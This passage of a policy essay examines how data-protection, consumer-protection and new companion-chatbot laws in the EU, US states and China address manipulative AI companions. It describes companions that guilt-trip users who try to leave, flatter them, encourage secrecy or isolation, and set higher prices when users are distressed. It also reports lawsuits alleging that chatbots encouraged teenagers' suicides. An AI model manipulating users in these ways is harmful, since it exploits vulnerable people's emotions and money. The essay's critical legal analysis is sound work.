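Data-protection law applies earlier, when the company collects and uses what people tell it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, and it can't collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. A woman who describes her bad day to get comfort has a reasonable complaint if the company uses her words to set a price. If the system infers that she is depressed, that inference is probably health data, and the company would usually need her explicit consent to use it.

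The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that affect them significantly. Cohen notes that European data-protection authorities think this right can cover targeted advertising that relies on knowledge of a person's vulnerabilities, such as showing adverts for high-interest loans to someone in financial difficulty. Automatically charging people more when they are distressed looks similar, though a court might not consider an extra five dollars a significant effect.

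The weak point of this right is that a company can get round it with the user's explicit consent. Cohen points out that people can't read thousands of pages of privacy policies or predict how a company will later use what they disclose. Refusing to share data doesn't fully protect a user either, because a system can learn from other people's data what someone similar tends to do.

The Garante's case against Replika shows both the strength and the limits of this approach. After its 2023 order, the regulator fined Luka €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had no proper legal basis for using people's data, gave them inadequate information and didn't check users' ages, although the company said that minors couldn't use the service.

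The Garante didn't have to prove that Replika had harmed or manipulated anyone, which made the case much easier than one under Article 5 would be. It also means the fine didn't settle whether Replika exploits lonely adults. A company could obtain valid consent, publish a clear privacy policy, exclude children, and still have its companion tell users that it will be hurt if they leave.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

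The United States has no general equivalent of Article 5 or the GDPR. The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used it against the dating company Match.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a company aims at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. DiPaola and Calo cite the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that acts sad to get its owners to buy a software upgrade. Hartzog thinks exploiting people's social reliance on a product in this way may be unfair or deceptive.

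A companion that says it will be hurt (d) resembles the sad vacuum cleaner, but the company could argue in its defence that users know they are talking to software, so no reasonable person would believe the remark. Namvarpour and colleagues found that people feel guilty even when they know they are talking to software, which is a good reason to think the defence doesn't address the remark's effect on users. But deception law is about false beliefs, and a person can feel guilty without having any.

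Unfairness may therefore be a better basis for a case. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Since 1980, the FTC's policy has been that a small harm to many people can be substantial. On this point, American law is more promising than Article 5 for challenging the surcharge (c), since the FTC could add up the five-dollar overcharges. The company would answer that users saw the price and could have refused it. The FTC could reply that they had no way of knowing that others paid less.

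The same policy is much less helpful for (d), because it says that emotional harm won't ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC would have to rely on the lost sleep or on money users spent because they felt guilty.

Since November 2025, a separate New York law has required most businesses that use a customer's personal data to set her price by algorithm to say so next to the price. As in Europe, the woman would learn that her price was personalised, but not that she was being charged more because of her bad day.

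## Rules on AI companions and emotional dependence

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company later that year. She objected to what the chatbots had said to him, and also alleged that Character.AI had designed them to seem human and to make children attached to them.

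The first American laws on AI companions mostly dealt with what a chatbot says, especially about suicide. Within about eighteen months, legislators had moved on to the relationship it offers, including whether it may claim to have feelings or use what a child told it in earlier conversations.

### Deaths, lawsuits and complaints

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wasn't prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage, and she let Garcia try to prove that the app was defective, as long as the claim concerned the app's design and not the ideas its characters expressed. Telos' *Protecting children's minds*, an advocacy essay, overstates the decision by presenting it as a ruling that the output was a defective product without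 First Amendment protection.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others brought by families, so no court decided whether she could prove her claim. By then, Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

Matthew and Maria Raine have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son Adam's suicide in April 2025. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that ChatGPT repeatedly told him to seek help. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, involving the deaths of three adults and one minor. No court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot's design caused a user's death.

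In January 2025 several campaign groups also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Replika for deceptive marketing and for encouraging emotional dependence. That September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC uses such orders to collect information, not to accuse anyone of breaking the law.

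### Reminders and crisis protocols

New York passed the first state law on companion chatbots in May 2025. According to Pluribus News, the law requires companies to keep reminding users that they aren't talking to a human and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), known as SB 243, followed in October. Every company that offers a companion chatbot must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish the details. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images. Adults are entitled to that notice about AI only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and few Replika users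 would make that mistake.

SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. That minimum helps users whose harm is hard to put a dollar value on, such as lost sleep. However, they can sue only over breaches of the law's duties, and none of those duties forbids a companion from making a user feel guilty for leaving.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have banned reward systems that encourage addictive use and required independent audits, according to the California Legislature's analysis, but the final version did neither. Rogers (2026) reports that child-safety groups that had backed the bill came to think the technology industry had watered it down. They preferred AB 1064, which would have kept AI companions away from minors if harm was foreseeable, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

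By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, though nine take effect only in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares all twelve. Each requires companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a crisis protocol. Oregon requires the most detailed protocol, because companies must use clinical expertise to decide what happens when someone remains suicidal after receiving a helpline number.

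Ten of the laws add protections for minors. They generally require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent sexual content, rewards for spending more time with the chatbot, and emotional manipulation, such as discouraging a child from asking adults for help. Connecticut instead forbids a company to offer minors a companion if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

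The crisis protocols are the least controversial part of these laws, and they protect adults too. But they apply only when a user shows signs of a crisis. They may never apply to a woman who stays up late every night because her AI companion sounds hurt, since she may never mention suicide.

### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on AI companions on October 28, 2026, according to the consultant Brinsa (2026) in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. The law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, and restricts twelve kinds of feature for users under 18.

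Some of the twelve features involve content that few people would defend, such as promoting suicide or describing sexual conduct, but most concern the chatbot's relationship with the child. The chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is alive or has human emotions, or imply that it has a personal relationship with her. It may not flatter her, make emotional appeals, offer personal opinions or ask about her feelings unprompted. It also may not encourage her to keep their conversations secret or cut herself off from people, and it may not put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails. The state attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship to the list.

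If the woman in the running case were fifteen, the companion's claim that it will be hurt if she leaves (d) would break this law on the first evening. The bill sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad to make young users feel guilty and stay. The attorney general wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company intended this, or that the girl suffered significant harm, which is the hardest thing to prove under the EU's ban on manipulation. The company could face a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. Unlike SB 243, S9051B gives the girl no right to sue.

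The same wording causes trouble for the companion that comforts her and lets her go (a). Brinsa cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or illegal flattery. The chatbot can answer a girl who writes that she is sad, but if she only seems sad, asking her how she feels may break the law.

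Industry groups complain that companies can't tell in advance what is allowed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wanted the law to protect only children under 13 (CCIA, 2026), pointed out in comments on an early version that a ban on encouraging self-isolation could cover ordinary public-health advice. A company facing large penalties may not risk giving such advice, even though an attorney general seems unlikely to sue over a chatbot telling a boy with flu to stay at home.

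The New York State Senate's first version of the bill would have stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me", an odd rule that legislators later fixed. But they made the bill stricter on flattery. The first version covered only flattery that a chatbot put ahead of the user's safety, while the final law covers all flattery.

S9051B applies to almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, whether or not the company calls it a companion. It exempts systems for customer service and for research or technical help, but only if they can't discuss anything else. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected to a similarly broad definition in an earlier version because it covered homework tools and language-learning apps.

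There is a good argument for a broad definition. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) concluded that policymakers gain nothing by separating "AI companions" from other chatbots that people use for companionship. Adam Raine, for instance, was using ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. But if a law covers homework tools, its list of banned behaviour needs to be short and precise. A ban on begging users to stay would not make a maths tutor less useful, but a ban on expressing opinions could stop a chatbot from giving a pupil feedback on her essay.

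California has since taken a different approach from New York's with SB 1119. According to Brinsa, the bill generally requires companies to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, and adds risk assessments and independent audits. A company whose chatbot gives one bad reply could show what it had done to prevent this. In New York, it is unclear whether a single bad reply makes a company liable.

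### The EU KIDS Act

Article 14 of the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would require companies offering AI companions and general chatbots to avoid features and system behaviours that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors.

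S9051B bans particular behaviours, whether or not a child becomes dependent. Article 14 instead requires companies to predict how their design will affect children. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) gives the example of a companion that remembers a child was lonely the day before, says it missed her and promises always to be there.

None of these messages looks harmful by itself, but over several months they might lead her to rely on the companion instead of people. Article 14 could cover this pattern even though no single message broke a rule.

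Roeingh worries that Article 14 doesn't expressly mention how companies train their models, although training can produce clingy behaviour that nobody asked for. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because the duty covers "system behaviors". A company would therefore be responsible for a guilt trip whether an engineer wrote it or the model learned it.

Children under 13 could use AI companions only through tools that their parents control. The European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* had called for a stricter rule, a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent.

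Parents may not know enough to exercise this control. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but the figure based on parents' answers was 26%. About one in six children of that age regularly used AI companions, although most of these services don't allow users under 13.

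The KIDS Act isn't law yet. The European Commission collected comments until 26 November 2026. It will pass a summary to the European Parliament and the Council, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. If both institutions adopt the proposal, the authorities that supervise the AI Act would enforce Article 14, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*

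| | California SB 243 | New York S9051B | EU KIDS Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional design | No rule | Restricts listed features | Bars simulated relationships likely to create dependence |
| Memory | No rule | No personal details from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago | No reuse of earlier conversations by default, except for safety |
| Age | Extra duties if the company knows the user is a minor | Company must check age before offering the listed features | Minors' rules apply unless the company has established that the user is an adult |
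| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | State attorney general | National authorities and, in some cases, EU bodies |

### What a chatbot may remember

Suppose a girl tells a chatbot one evening that she has thought about killing herself. The next morning, she opens a new conversation and asks how many of her mother's sleeping pills are safe to take. A chatbot that remembers the first conversation should treat the question as a warning sign, but one that doesn't may treat it as an ordinary question about medicine.

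S9051B seems to stop the chatbot from using what she said. Only ten hours have passed, but the law also bars the use of personal information from any previous session, and it has no exception for emergencies. It doesn't define a session, so a company might argue that the two conversations are one session. The Future of Privacy Forum gives a less extreme example, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts.

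The KIDS Act handles this better because it lets a chatbot reuse earlier conversations where safety requires it. For example, a company could keep a separate record of serious risks that the chatbot consults only when a child may be in danger. That record would contain very sensitive information about the child, so the company would need strict limits on who can see it and how long it is kept.

Memory limits would have a real drawback, and it is unclear how much dependence they would prevent. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, access to earlier chats mattered much less than a warm manner, although memory might matter more to a teenager over a year than it did to adults over a month.

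The better argument for memory limits is that they make it harder to exploit a user's weaknesses. A system that can't use last month's conversations has fewer clues about which users feel guilty easily or have nobody else to talk to. But it can still exploit what a user says in the current conversation, such as when a child says she is lonely.

### Testing for dependence before release

The KIDS Act would require companies to assess risks before they release a companion. The SAFE KIDS Act, a bill in the US Congress, would similarly require an assessment before launch, before every major update and once a year, according to the Office of Senator Curtis' *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (2026). Checking updates makes sense because an update made ChatGPT very flattering in April 2025.

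Companies can test for some of the behaviour that worries legislators. They can check for guilt trips by having the companion talk with invented users, and they can run a month-long trial like Kirk and colleagues' to find out which version of the companion makes people more attached.

Dependence itself is much harder to test for, because failed attempts to cut down take time to appear. Severe cases may also be rare. If one user in 1,000 became severely dependent within a year, a year-long trial with 2,000 people would have about a 14% chance of including none. Even if two participants became dependent, the company couldn't be sure the companion was responsible.

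A trial on children would have to give some of them a design that the company suspects is harmful, which few ethics committees would approve. Results from adults may not apply to children, and as Roeingh points out, the same design may affect a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differently.

So tests before release can reveal that a companion behaves badly, but they can't show that it is safe. Companies also need to monitor how it affects users after release. They could start by asking users whether they want to use it less. In the French survey, 59% of teenagers who used AI companions said they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general-purpose AI. Galissaire warns that this isn't evidence of addiction, but a company whose figure rose after an update would have good reason to investigate.

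The KIDS Act would require monitoring after release but exempts micro and small enterprises. This exemption looks like a mistake for AI companions. A firm with twenty employees can build a popular companion on a model it rents from another company, and its users can become as dependent as a larger firm's.

### Whether reminders weaken attachment

All twelve state laws require disclosure, so it matters whether telling people that a chatbot is AI makes them less attached to it. Good direct evidence seems to be lacking. A proper test would remind randomly chosen users that the chatbot is AI, then compare their attachment with that of the other users several months later.

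Indirect evidence suggests that reminding users they are talking to an AI may not prevent attachment. Kirk and colleagues and Namvarpour and colleagues both studied people who became attached to systems they knew were artificial. A reminder can correct the mistaken belief that a chatbot is human, but most attached users don't hold that belief.

Reminders probably help younger children most. The Senate Commerce Committee's *S.4199 Markey Substitute (as modified again)* (2026), another federal bill, includes a finding that minors are especially likely to mistake a chatbot for a human and to tell it sensitive things as a result.

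Break reminders interrupt the conversation and give the user a chance to leave. But SB 243 requires them only every three hours, so a boy who talks to his companion for two and a half hours every night might never see one. A reminder at bedtime would be more useful.

It may also help to tell people what the system is doing, as well as what it is. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, labelling a chatbot's manipulative replies greatly reduced its influence. If a companion says it will be hurt if the user leaves, the app could show a notice that the companion has no feelings to hurt and that the user can leave at any time. But a company that can detect such a message and label it could block it instead.

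### China's rules for all ages

China's rules on AI companions apply to the whole public. Five government agencies published them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Just Security explains that they cover services that simulate a person's personality and way of thinking and keep up an emotional interaction with users. Customer service and work tools are exempt.

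Xinhua (2026) reported that companies must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis, limit excessive use and give users control over their personal data. The December 2025 draft would also have forbidden companies to design products with the goal of replacing people's social lives or inducing dependence. Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, which had previously focused on controlling content.

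The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, mentions concern about older adults as well as minors. This is sensible, because an isolated 80-year-old widower may rely on an AI companion as heavily as a teenager does.

A company has to monitor adults' moods to notice when one is distressed, and it could use the same mood estimates to sell to them. The rules also forbid misuse of users' information, but users have to trust companies to obey and officials to enforce this. Monitoring only for signs of immediate danger would reveal less about people than monitoring for every kind of sadness.

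Strict rules can also lead companies to close a service instead of improving it, as several large Chinese companies did in July. A law could reduce the harm to users by requiring companies to notify them before closing a service.

### Why most rules protect only minors

American and European legislators have several reasons to concentrate on children. Children are still developing, and they can't consent to many other things that adults can. The best-known lawsuits concern teenagers. Restrictions on children are also easier to defend against the charge of paternalism, and American courts give legislators more room to restrict what children see than what adults see.

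These are good reasons for protecting children more, but they don't justify leaving adults with almost no protection. The Virginia report found documented emotional harm among users in general, especially those who turned to chatbots for intimacy or mental-health support. Just Security also argues that the risk affects all generations and that the US should regulate it federally.

New York's law affects adults too, because a company must withhold the restricted features from everyone until it has checked their age. The woman in the running case would start with a companion that isn't allowed to say it will be hurt, but the company could switch that behaviour on once she proved she was an adult.

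Age checks also reduce users' privacy. A man who wants to talk to a chatbot about his divorce may not want to show his passport first. S9051B reduces this problem by requiring companies to offer more than one method, including one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and normally to delete the information immediately. The federal GUARD Act would go further than New York. It would require robust age verification for all chatbot users and ban minors from AI companions altogether, according to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions*.

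A rule could require companies to stop their AI companions from using guilt to keep people talking, or from discouraging people who try to delete their accounts. If it applied to everyone, it wouldn't need age checks, and few adults would lose anything they value. The rule wouldn't restrict access to companions, so the anti-paternalist argument has little force against it.

The speech objection is harder to answer. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says that S9051B's vague language raises First Amendment concerns. The ban on personal opinions seems most open to challenge, because it restricts what a chatbot may say on any subject. Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas its characters express might protect a narrower rule, such as one against companions pleading with users who say goodbye. Those pleas add little to public debate. But a chatbot's design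 works through its words, so a court could still treat the rule as a restriction on speech.

Rules on pricing and offers avoid most of this difficulty. A legislature could forbid companies from using an estimate of a customer's distress to set her price or time an offer, regardless of her age or what the chatbot says. SB 243 and S9051B contain no such rule, so a company that obeyed both could still charge the woman fifteen dollars because she had a bad day. In Europe, more may depend on the Digital Fairness Act, which the children's rights network Eurochild described in November 2026 as an important step against unfair commercial practices online.
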